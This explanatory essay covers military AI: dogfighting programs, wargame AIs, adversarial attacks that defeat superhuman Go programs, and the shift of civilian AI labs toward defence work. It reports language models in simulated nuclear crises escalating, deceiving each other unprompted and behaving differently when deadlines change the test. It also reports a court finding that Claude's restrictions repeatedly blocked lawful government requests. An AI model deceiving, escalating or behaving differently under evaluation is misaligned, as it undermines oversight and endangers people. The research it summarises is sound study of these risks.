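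The idea that AI can speed up decisions is the easiest to accept, but the time saved matters less when the other steps are slow. Suppose an army needs 20 minutes to find a missile launcher, 10 minutes to decide to attack it and 30 minutes for its own missile to fly there. Instant decisions would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50. AI might also shorten the search, but not the missile's flight. Quick decisions matter far more in cyberattacks and the defence of ships, where travel times are very short.

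The claim that speed decides battles has good historical support. In May 1940 German tank commanders moved faster than the French high command could follow, partly because General Gamelin's headquarters had no radio, and France fell in six weeks. A year later the German army won even larger battles in the Soviet Union at a similar pace, but Germany lost the war because the Soviet Union had enough land, people and factories to survive the defeats. Fast decisions can also be bad ones. The computer-controlled radar in DARPA's story reacted instantly to four aircraft and lost them all.

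The name of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt illustrates the difference between winning a battle and winning a war. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders provided the guidance on setting up the command, which Hegseth announced at a Marine base in Virginia. English archers helped to defeat a much larger French army at Agincourt in 1415, but England lost the Hundred Years War.

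People disagree most about whether humans must leave combat decisions to machines. The question is hard to settle because human approval has failed to prevent accidents both when the machine was wrong and when it was right. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but sailors under pressure reported that it was descending towards them.

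Some of the strongest doubts about military AI come from Chinese experts, who have good reason to want it to work. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of those 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Many worried that AI systems would be unreliable and that nobody could explain or predict their decisions. They feared attacks on friendly troops, civilian deaths and the accidental escalation of a crisis.

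Their complaints about data are especially relevant to methods that came from games. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data for training. Some authors thought its exercises were too small and too gentle to fill the gap. Others described military simulations as slow and expensive, unlike the simulators for board games. Authors at a naval academy in Dalian wrote that some military records existed only on paper. Even a war would not completely solve the problem, because the enemy tries to deceive and it may be hard to tell afterwards what a sensor had seen.

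Bresnick chose these 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they don't show how common such doubts are in China. Chinese authors who criticise the PLA also take a professional risk, and some probably kept their worst fears to themselves. Some of the criticism is now out of date. Several authors thought AI could not reason or handle abstract ideas, and the models of 2026 do both well, but better reasoning doesn't make up for missing combat data or poor sensors.

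Most of the doubters still wanted China to build these systems, because they thought AI offered the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. Some of their worries are also reasons to give machines more freedom. They expected communications to fail in a major war, and a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either decide for itself or abandon its mission. Jamming, rather than speed, then removes the person from the decision. An army could respond with better radio links, or by letting cut-off drones attack only targets that a person had already chosen.

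Human control also takes several forms. A captain may let a computer shoot down incoming missiles for the next ten minutes within a marked area of sea, but still decide whether to attack a port. The need for speed is a strong reason to automate the missile defense, but a weak reason to automate the decision about the port, which can wait an hour. Kania similarly wrote in 2017 that the hard question was which missions automation would help and which it would make riskier.

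The final step, that the leader in AI will win, assumes that a lead in technology becomes a lead in war. In October 2026 an article in PLA Daily opened with Friedrich Engels's view that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. But armies with similar technology have changed in very different ways. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some were better armoured. Germany had concentrated its tanks in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and radios, while France had spread many of its tanks among slower units. Kania gives another example from the end of the Cold War. The United States led in the computers and sensors needed for precision strikes, but Soviet theorists were the first to work out how these would change war, though the Soviet Union couldn't build enough of the equipment to benefit from the idea.

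Hegseth's memorandum partly accepts this, because he worries less about inventing better models than about getting soldiers to use the ones American companies already sell. A country with the best models could still lose its advantage if its officers didn't trust them, or trusted them too much.

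## From simulation to combat with machine pilots and machine commanders

Soldiers have a practical reason to care about game-playing AI only if methods that master games will also master fighting. That is reasonable to expect under four conditions: the simulator in which a program trains must be faithful to the real world, the score must match the military aim, the training opponents must resemble the enemy, and people must be able to catch the program's failures before they do serious harm.

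Go has a perfectly faithful simulator, because the simulator is the game. In war there is always a simulation gap, the difference between the simulator a program was trained in and the world it is used in. Suppose a simulated drone keeps radio contact out to ten miles, but in combat enemy jamming cuts it off at six. Training will then reward plans that need the radio at eight miles, and those plans will fail in combat. More training can make this worse, because the program gets better at exploiting the simulator's errors. Engineers can vary the simulated range between four and twelve miles so that the program learns not to depend on it, but this only protects against errors that somebody has thought of.

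### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's managers looked for a part of warfare that resembled a game and chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. Tim Grayson, who ran the office in charge, called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. He thought machines were still a long way from making the strategic decisions in an air battle.

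In 2019 DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, to write programs that could fly a simulated F-16 armed only with its nose gun. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest and supplied practice opponents. The simplest flew straight ahead at a fixed speed, and the best learned by self-play. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory saved old versions of its program, rated them the way chess players are rated, and usually picked the stronger ones as opponents for the new version. The paper cites the results in Go and StarCraft II as evidence that reinforcement learning can beat human experts.

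At the first trial, in November 2019, the programs struggled to keep their aircraft under control, but by the finals in August 2020 they were shooting each other down. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Its program, Falco, then won all five duels against an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, who was identified only by his call sign, Banger.

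AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that had trained in a league of rivals, inspired Heron's method, according to The Decoder. Aviation Week reports that Heron trained 102 AI pilots. They differed in their rewards, their ways of controlling the aircraft and their kinds of neural network. Falco fought all of them, so it could not succeed by learning to beat one style of flying. Lockheed Martin's program came second without a league. It divided the work between a network that chose a tactic and several specialised networks that carried it out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the F-16 instructors' course 5–0.

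### What "4 billion" means

Reports differ on how much training Falco had. Aviation Week gives "at least 4 billion training examples" but also refers to billions of dogfights and the equivalent of 30 years' experience. DIGIT reports "over 4 billion simulations".

The 4 billion figure makes most sense as a count of single decisions. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, so 4 billion decisions would take about 12.7 years of flying, which fits another common estimate of 12 years. The five fights against Banger averaged about two minutes each, so 4 billion whole fights would last some 15,000 years. To fit them into Falco's roughly five weeks of training, Heron would have had to simulate about 1,300 fights every second. Four billion decisions would make up only about 3.3 million two-minute fights, fewer than a tenth of the 44 million games AlphaZero played to learn chess.

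Twelve years is still far more practice than Banger's 2,000 hours, which is about 12 weeks of continuous flying.

### What the simulator gave away

| | Simulated dogfight | Real air combat |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the enemy | Exact position and speed at every moment | Estimates from radar, other sensors and eyesight |
| Gun | A cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, which damaged anything inside it | Bullets that take time to arrive, with enough for about five seconds of firing |
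| Opponents | One aircraft with a gun | Often several aircraft, armed with missiles |
| Strain on the pilot | None | Turns that press the pilot down with several times his own weight |

Falco's greatest advantage was probably that the simulator always supplied the exact point to aim at, while Banger had to find his opponent through a low-resolution virtual-reality headset. At 3,000 feet the cone was only about 52 feet wide, and an aircraft crossing at 600 miles an hour covers 88 feet in a tenth of a second. A sensor report that arrived that late could leave Falco aiming where its opponent no longer was.

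Banger also had habits from training that the program lacked. To prevent collisions, American training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict nearly head-on shots. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the trials, but Banger said he wasn't comfortable flying that way and that the AI would exploit this. The rules would not apply in a real war, so Falco could keep this part of its advantage outside the simulator. DIGIT reports that the contest limited Falco to forces a human pilot could bear, so it didn't win by making turns no person could stand.

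The score was also simpler than a commander's aim. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that Falco won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin's program when the two flew nose to nose, both doing damage, because Falco kept its cone on the target slightly longer. An air force might accept that trade for a cheap drone, but it would not want a pilot to take the same gamble if he could turn away and fire a missile later. DeMay and colleagues add that rewarding intermediate steps to speed up learning often encourages unintended behaviour. For example, a program that earned points for keeping its nose towards the enemy might do so indefinitely without closing in.

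The trials were weakest as a test of whether an enemy could find a flaw in the program. Heron's programmers could not change Falco between the five fights, but Banger could change his tactics, and in the last fight he descended towards the minimum altitude. This was sensible, because in earlier trials Heron's programs had flown below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had since fixed the fault, and Banger lost again, though he lasted longer. He had much less time to look for another flaw in five fights than Pim Niemeijer had in three weeks against the Stratego program Ataraxos.

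### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022, programs from four organisations, including APL, flew a real fighter, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to fly under computer control and to imitate other aircraft. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. DARPA had planned to fly small drones first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more.

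By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights, and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Some changes took less than a day. That month the aircraft fought mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A's cockpit, but the AI flew the aircraft.

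Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won, citing national security, but said the AI had "performed well in general". They also said that the contest was never the main purpose of the tests. DARPA wanted to show that pilots could trust an AI to fly safely, and it said that the X-62A had never broken the human rules for safe flight. That is good evidence that the AI could control the aircraft safely, but it doesn't show that Falco would have repeated its 5–0 simulator win in a real jet.

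Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, pointed out that there was no procedure for certifying that an aircraft controlled by a machine-learning program was safe to fly, partly because the program's reasoning can be opaque. Inspectors can check a conventional autopilot's rules one by one. They have to rely much more on tests for a neural network, which has only weights, and a test can miss the situation in which the network fails. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, showed his confidence by riding in the X-62A while the AI pursued a crewed jet.

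Chinese researchers have done similar work. In June 2021 China's military press reported that an AI opponent had shot down Fang Guoyu, a leading fighter pilot, in a simulator. In 2023 a team under Huang Juntao, at an aerodynamics research centre in Sichuan, described a real dogfight between two small drones, one flown by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. The remote pilot had a poorer view than a pilot in a cockpit would have, so this was a weaker test of skill than the American one, but the Chinese team, unlike the Americans, published who won.

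### Machine pilots in 2026

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights between real fighters. Flying skills learned in simulation have therefore carried over to real aircraft fairly well, which makes sense because engineers have spent half a century measuring how an F-16 flies and can program most of that behavior into a simulator.

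Sensors are the harder part. In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a T-38 training jet using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier programs had used simulated data. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports 27 interceptions in eight flights. An infrared sensor detects an aircraft's heat, which shows its direction well but its distance much less directly, so the program no longer had the perfect information that Falco had. The sensor's makers and the Air Force had still arranged the target, and nobody tried to deceive the sensor with flares.

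In another programme, engineers have fitted standard F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to an AI by flipping a switch. DARPA (2026) announced that one of these aircraft was flying with an AI in July, with a pilot still on board. The next aim is combat beyond visual range, which resembles poker more than the dogfights did because several aircraft on each side fire missiles at opponents they know only through their sensors. DARPA's programme description, *AIR*, lists "previously avoided research dimensions": complete sensors, larger battles, changing conditions, and uncertainty about the enemy, including deception. These are most of the differences between an air battle and a game. Valpiani, by now a brigadier general, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust an AI in such a fight.

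The Air Force is buying aircraft before DARPA has answered these questions. In 2026 it ordered production of two models of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, and chose six companies to compete for the software. It plans to buy more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade and eventually to have about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. One of the software companies is Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in July 2021, as Selinger reported in *Artificial intelligence firms Shield AI, Heron Systems join forces*. In November 2026 Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of the drones in formation and through tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Stassis (2026) describes this as a first in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air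 combat maneuvers*.

This is the clearest connection between a game and an armed aircraft. DeepMind built a league for StarCraft, Heron copied the idea for dogfights, Shield AI bought Heron, and the Air Force now pays Shield AI for software. But the connection is through companies and people, and it doesn't prove that Hivemind still uses a league or even much reinforcement learning. The Air Force's contract announcement doesn't describe how any of the suppliers train their programs.

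Both drone models have fired a missile at a digital target, one in July and the other, from inside its weapons bay, in a test reported on 1 December. The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same statement, General Dale White said that they can carry out "the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two descriptions are compatible if a person chooses the target and orders the shot, and the drone then aims and launches the missile. They would be harder to reconcile if the "parameters" were an area of sky and a type of aircraft.

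### Machine commanders

A machine commander has to decide what a whole force should do, rather than fly one aircraft as a machine pilot does. Its officers' lack of experience gave the PLA a particular reason to want one. In *Learning Without Fighting* (China Brief, 2019), Kania describes how the PLA's leaders, worried about "peace disease" after decades without a war, turned to wargames, and to AI that plays them, partly to make up for this inexperience.

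In September 2017 a program called Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven games to one at a forum held at the PLA's National Defense University. In December it beat leading teams again, three to one. The following April, an "AI commander" called Xiao Yi beat players from the Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two in a contest run by a Chinese rocket-building academy.

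The contests were short, and even if the two sides had been equally good, a program would have won at least seven of eight games about 3.5 per cent of the time and at least six about 14 per cent of the time. So Prophet was probably better than the teams it met, while Xiao Yi's result could easily have been luck. Some of the opponents were researchers and students, not experienced commanders. Kania calls AlphaGo "an inspiration of sorts" for this work, because it had invented better stratagems than a human player in a game that resembles a wargame. She doesn't report that Prophet or Xiao Yi used AlphaGo's methods, so the influence of Go is clearer here on what the PLA hoped for than on how it built the programs.

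A wargame can also hide the simulation gap. Prophet had no trouble moving from training to its matches because both used the same rules, but those rules and the scoring were somebody's guess about war. Suppose a land wargame gives 50 points for holding a hill and takes away 5 for each tank lost. A good program will give up as many as nine tanks for the hill, even if the army will need them next week and can do without the hill. Human players would have the same incentive, so a referee would see nothing wrong.

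Chinese planners hoped to use AI to play the enemy in exercises, giving officers a more realistic opponent than a colleague playing the American side. A program that attacks foolishly in an exercise wastes only time, but it is a much more serious mistake if officers come to believe that a real enemy would attack the same way. Kania asks whether the PLA might overestimate how far such lessons apply to war.

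Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker program Libratus with Noam Brown, founded a company called Strategy Robot in 2018 to adapt his laboratory's methods for government use, including wargames. Wired reported in January 2019 that the company had a two-year Army contract worth up to $10 million. Poker methods suit military problems in which being unpredictable helps, as it did for the bomber crew, but Sandholm gave few details. The contract shows that the Pentagon was interested in the method, but not whether it worked.

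Ender's Foundry, the simulation project in Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, addresses the simulation gap. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office says the project is meant to improve AI simulations with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". This means developers should test their software in simulation as they write it, and results from real operations should be used to correct the simulation. If drones in an exercise lost contact at six miles but the simulator had assumed a range of ten, operators would send back the data, and developers would correct the simulator and retrain the program.

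This is sensible, but it will work best for American equipment. An exercise over Nevada can measure an American radio much better than a Chinese jammer, and an enemy may keep its best jammer switched off until the war starts.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Even a perfect simulator doesn't ensure that the training opponents resemble the enemy. The best evidence comes from Go. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play with methods based on AlphaZero's, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies. The adversary eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs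 could easily beat the adversary.

The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. In Go, a group is captured when no empty point is left beside it. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, though a moderately good human player would see the danger. Few such rings presumably appeared in KataGo's self-play, because a good opponent would seldom try to build one.

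People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. An earlier version of the attack was less convincing because it exploited a technicality in how computers score unfinished positions, whereas the ring made KataGo misjudge which stones were alive.

Repairs have only partly worked. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three of them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a new adversary against each repaired program.

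| Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers alternate between training the attacker and the defender, over several rounds | 81% |
| Researchers replace the network with a transformer, a different design | 78% |

The repairs protected well against the old attack, but new adversaries found variations on the ring or other mistakes. Even in a game with two colours of stone and exact rules, researchers who knew about the weakness had not managed to remove it, though the results don't show that a robust Go program is impossible.

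A military program might be safer in one respect, because the adversary needed a copy of KataGo and millions of moves of practice, and an enemy would not normally have either. The same adversary only occasionally beat Go programs it had not trained against, although Pelrine could adapt the trick to them. But enemies can capture crashed drones, and the attackers who fooled the radar in DARPA's story already owned one. If an air force puts the same program in 1,000 aircraft, a trick that works against one may work against all of them. Buying software from competing companies, as the American Air Force plans to do, reduces this danger if the programs really differ.

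### Language models in simulated crises

Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of history, strategy and fiction, rather than from practising war in a simulator. Researchers then put them in a simulated crisis to see what military decisions they make.

The best-known early experiment was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues published in 2024. In each run, a single model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each day every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending messages to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

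All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the simulation started calmly. A few used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its explanation for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rong and Hu mentioned this kind of research in PLA Daily. The models were weak by present standards, and no army would use a version without safety training as an adviser, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

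Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, used much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and an action, so it could signal restraint while attacking. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

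At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave way to its opponent, even when it was losing badly, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They responded to threats more often by escalating than by retreating. They also deceived each other without being instructed to, and reasoned at length about what the other side believed.

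GPT-5.2's results are the most useful for anyone testing such a system. In games with no fixed end, it was cautious and lost every time. When Payne set a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games, partly by escalating sharply as the last turn approached. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that the model was too restrained to be dangerous.

There are good reasons not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a forecast. Payne's rules shaped the incentives, and a deadline makes a late attack attractive because the game ends before the attacker can suffer for it. The crisis was a game, and the models may have treated it as one. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at Princeton, suggested that models may not understand stakes as people do. The sample of 21 games among three models is also too small to predict how the next model will behave.

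The results also need to be compared with human play. In a 2018 study of American wargames from the Cold War, Reid Pauly found that senior officials and officers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in play, but those games had different rules from Payne's. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, made a more direct comparison by giving 214 national security experts and several language models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The people and the models agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the discussion. Telling the models to play pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a serious fault in a program meant to stand in for a particular enemy.

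Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter object that researchers have been too quick to conclude that armed forces should keep language models out of such work. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they made two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame and greatly reduced the escalation. Their result suggests that some of the alarming behaviour comes from careless use of the models. But like the first repair to KataGo, it shows only that users can correct a fault they have already seen. A president with an hour to decide might not recognise strange advice from a persuasive model, whereas the X-62A's safety pilot could take the controls as soon as the aircraft did something strange.

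## Dual use and how civilian AI laboratories became military suppliers

The language models in Payne's nuclear games came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which built them for office work, programming and conversation. All three companies have also worked for the Pentagon. A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, as ammonia does in fertiliser and explosives. That definition covers almost anything useful, including lorries and tinned food, so people who argue about dual use often mean different things. They may mean that an army could use a technology as it is, that someone has adapted it for war, or that a company sells to armed forces, even if it sells them only payroll software.

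| | Can an army use it as it is? | What would adapting it take? | Has its maker sold it to armed forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Only to play Go | A new simulator, a new score and new training | No known sale |
| Image classifier trained on everyday photographs | Barely, since it has seldom seen a lorry from above | Thousands of labelled aerial pictures and some retraining | Google supplied image recognition for Project Maven |
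| General-purpose language model | Yes, to summarise, translate, write code and draft plans | Secure computers, secret data and sometimes fewer refusals | Yes, several companies have |

AlphaGo itself is harmless, but DeepMind published its methods, and others could reuse them for free. Heron Systems, for example, borrowed the idea of AlphaStar's league for its dogfighting program. Language models take far less work to adapt for military use. In *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper report from August, an official says the Pentagon integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Without the years of engineering that once held back military use, any limits on a language model have to come from the law, the contract or what the model has been trained to refuse.

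### DeepMind's condition and Google's pledge

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They later said that, as a condition of the sale, Google had agreed to bar the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work and to set up an ethics board. The companies did not publish the agreement and Google never named the board's members, so outsiders can't check how long the ban was to last or who could enforce it. The ban covered DeepMind's technology but not the rest of Google's.

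In 2017 Google's cloud business began supplying software that Project Maven used to search drone video. Most employees learned of the contract in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". The protesters thought finding a truck in the video was part of attacking it, because the analyst who confirmed the image might pass it to someone who could order a strike.

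On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The wording was open to interpretation, because the same software can find a lost hiker or a target in drone video, and its principal purpose depends on the customer. Other companies did the work on Maven after the revolt led Google to withdraw.

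That July, Hassabis and his two DeepMind co-founders signed a more specific public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Google's return to defence work

Google had never left the defence market entirely. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022, Google won a share of Pentagon cloud work worth up to $9 billion in total. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts.

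In February 2025 Google deleted the list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law. But an employee who could once object that a contract was for a weapon now has to argue that Google has weighed the benefits and risks wrongly.

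Five months later the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In April 2026 Google agreed to supply Gemini for classified work. According to Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), which cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo, the deal covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The exact wording is secret, but it could determine which weapons are excluded. For example, a drone whose operator has ten seconds to press a stop button might not count as fully autonomous. The limits would also have little effect if Google has no way to find out when soldiers break them.

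EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to provide AI on classified networks.

Alex Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the deal and then resigned, describes the dispute in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, but the company then quietly signed the deal. Hassabis told staff that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to believe if he meant the 2018 principles, but it could be true of the 2025 version. Turner is not a neutral witness, but other staff also left. A Google director resigned in June, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

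Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She stopped work the day after Google announced the classified contract and resigned in October. She was objecting to the company's customers rather than to her own research, which was civilian.

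Other employees have stayed and tried to form a union. On 12 November two British unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind staff for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing Wired. A DeepMind spokesman said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset". Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Such a right would protect the people who refuse, but Google could give the same work to someone else. The protesters of 2018 achieved more by persuading the company to drop a contract.

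### Military-civil fusion in China

The Chinese government calls its policy of bringing civilian technology into the armed forces military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*). Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later set up a commission for it, which he chaired. Officials were to open military contracts to private companies, let soldiers and civilians share laboratories, and move inventions both from civilian to military use and from military to civilian use.

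Most of the policy consists of incentives, such as investment funds, industrial parks and easier licences for companies that want military work, although American officials have often described it as an order to every Chinese company to hand over its technology. Other laws do allow the state to compel companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a mobilisation law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian property in an emergency. A Chinese company can decline to bid for a drone contract, but it would find it very hard to refuse a direct request from the state, and even harder to challenge one in court.

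The policy has probably widened the PLA's choice of suppliers without replacing the ones it had. Bresnick, who studied Chinese doubts about military AI, later analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, working with Cole McFaul and Daniel Chou. The old state-owned defence companies still led, but many newer private companies and civilian universities had also won work. Public notices leave out the most secret purchases, and they don't show whether what the PLA bought worked.

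The PLA can also use commercial models without their makers' help. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering program called ChatBIT. They based it on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in Beijing. Within days of the report, Meta gave American defence agencies and contractors permission to use Llama. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models, which are also free to download. The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants such models, but weaker evidence that it relies on them, because a tender is only a request for offers.

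### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Hegseth's order that AI contracts permit "any lawful use" led to a fight with the American company Anthropic. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026), Anthropic was then the only company that had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

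The demand for "any lawful use" would cover autonomous weapons, since no American law bans them. The Pentagon's main limit on them is its own directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and can be rewritten by the department. Government agencies can also legally buy a great deal of data about Americans from commercial brokers. A team of analysts might need weeks to assemble one person's movements, purchases and contacts from such records, while a language model could do it for millions of people. Under the clause, the government's lawyers would decide what was acceptable in both weapons and surveillance.

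Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates of the dispute from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers that an enemy could use for spying or sabotage. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and Anthropic sued.

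*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that in mid-July the Air Force passed the order on by letter to many of the country's biggest military contractors. They had to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, one day before the 180 days ran out, or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month they heard they could ignore the letter for now.

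Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Senior NSA officials argued that repairing the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, and a former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". In June, however, Defense One (2026) had reported, citing an official, that the NSA's red teams, who attack friendly systems to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because they had been using it under an Anthropic early-access programme.

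Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about two versions of the ban, which rested on different laws.

| | Northern California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Three appeal judges, who split 2–1 |
| Measures in dispute | One supply chain label, an order to federal agencies to cut ties, and a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | A second label, which excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a law of 2018 |
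| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | The Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk |

The Pentagon's case is mostly about reliability. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether their contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through, and a supplier's executives were not elected to decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out.

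Anthropic argued that it had stated its limits openly and that the government was retaliating against it for speaking out. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the judge who dissented in Washington, accepted much of this. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

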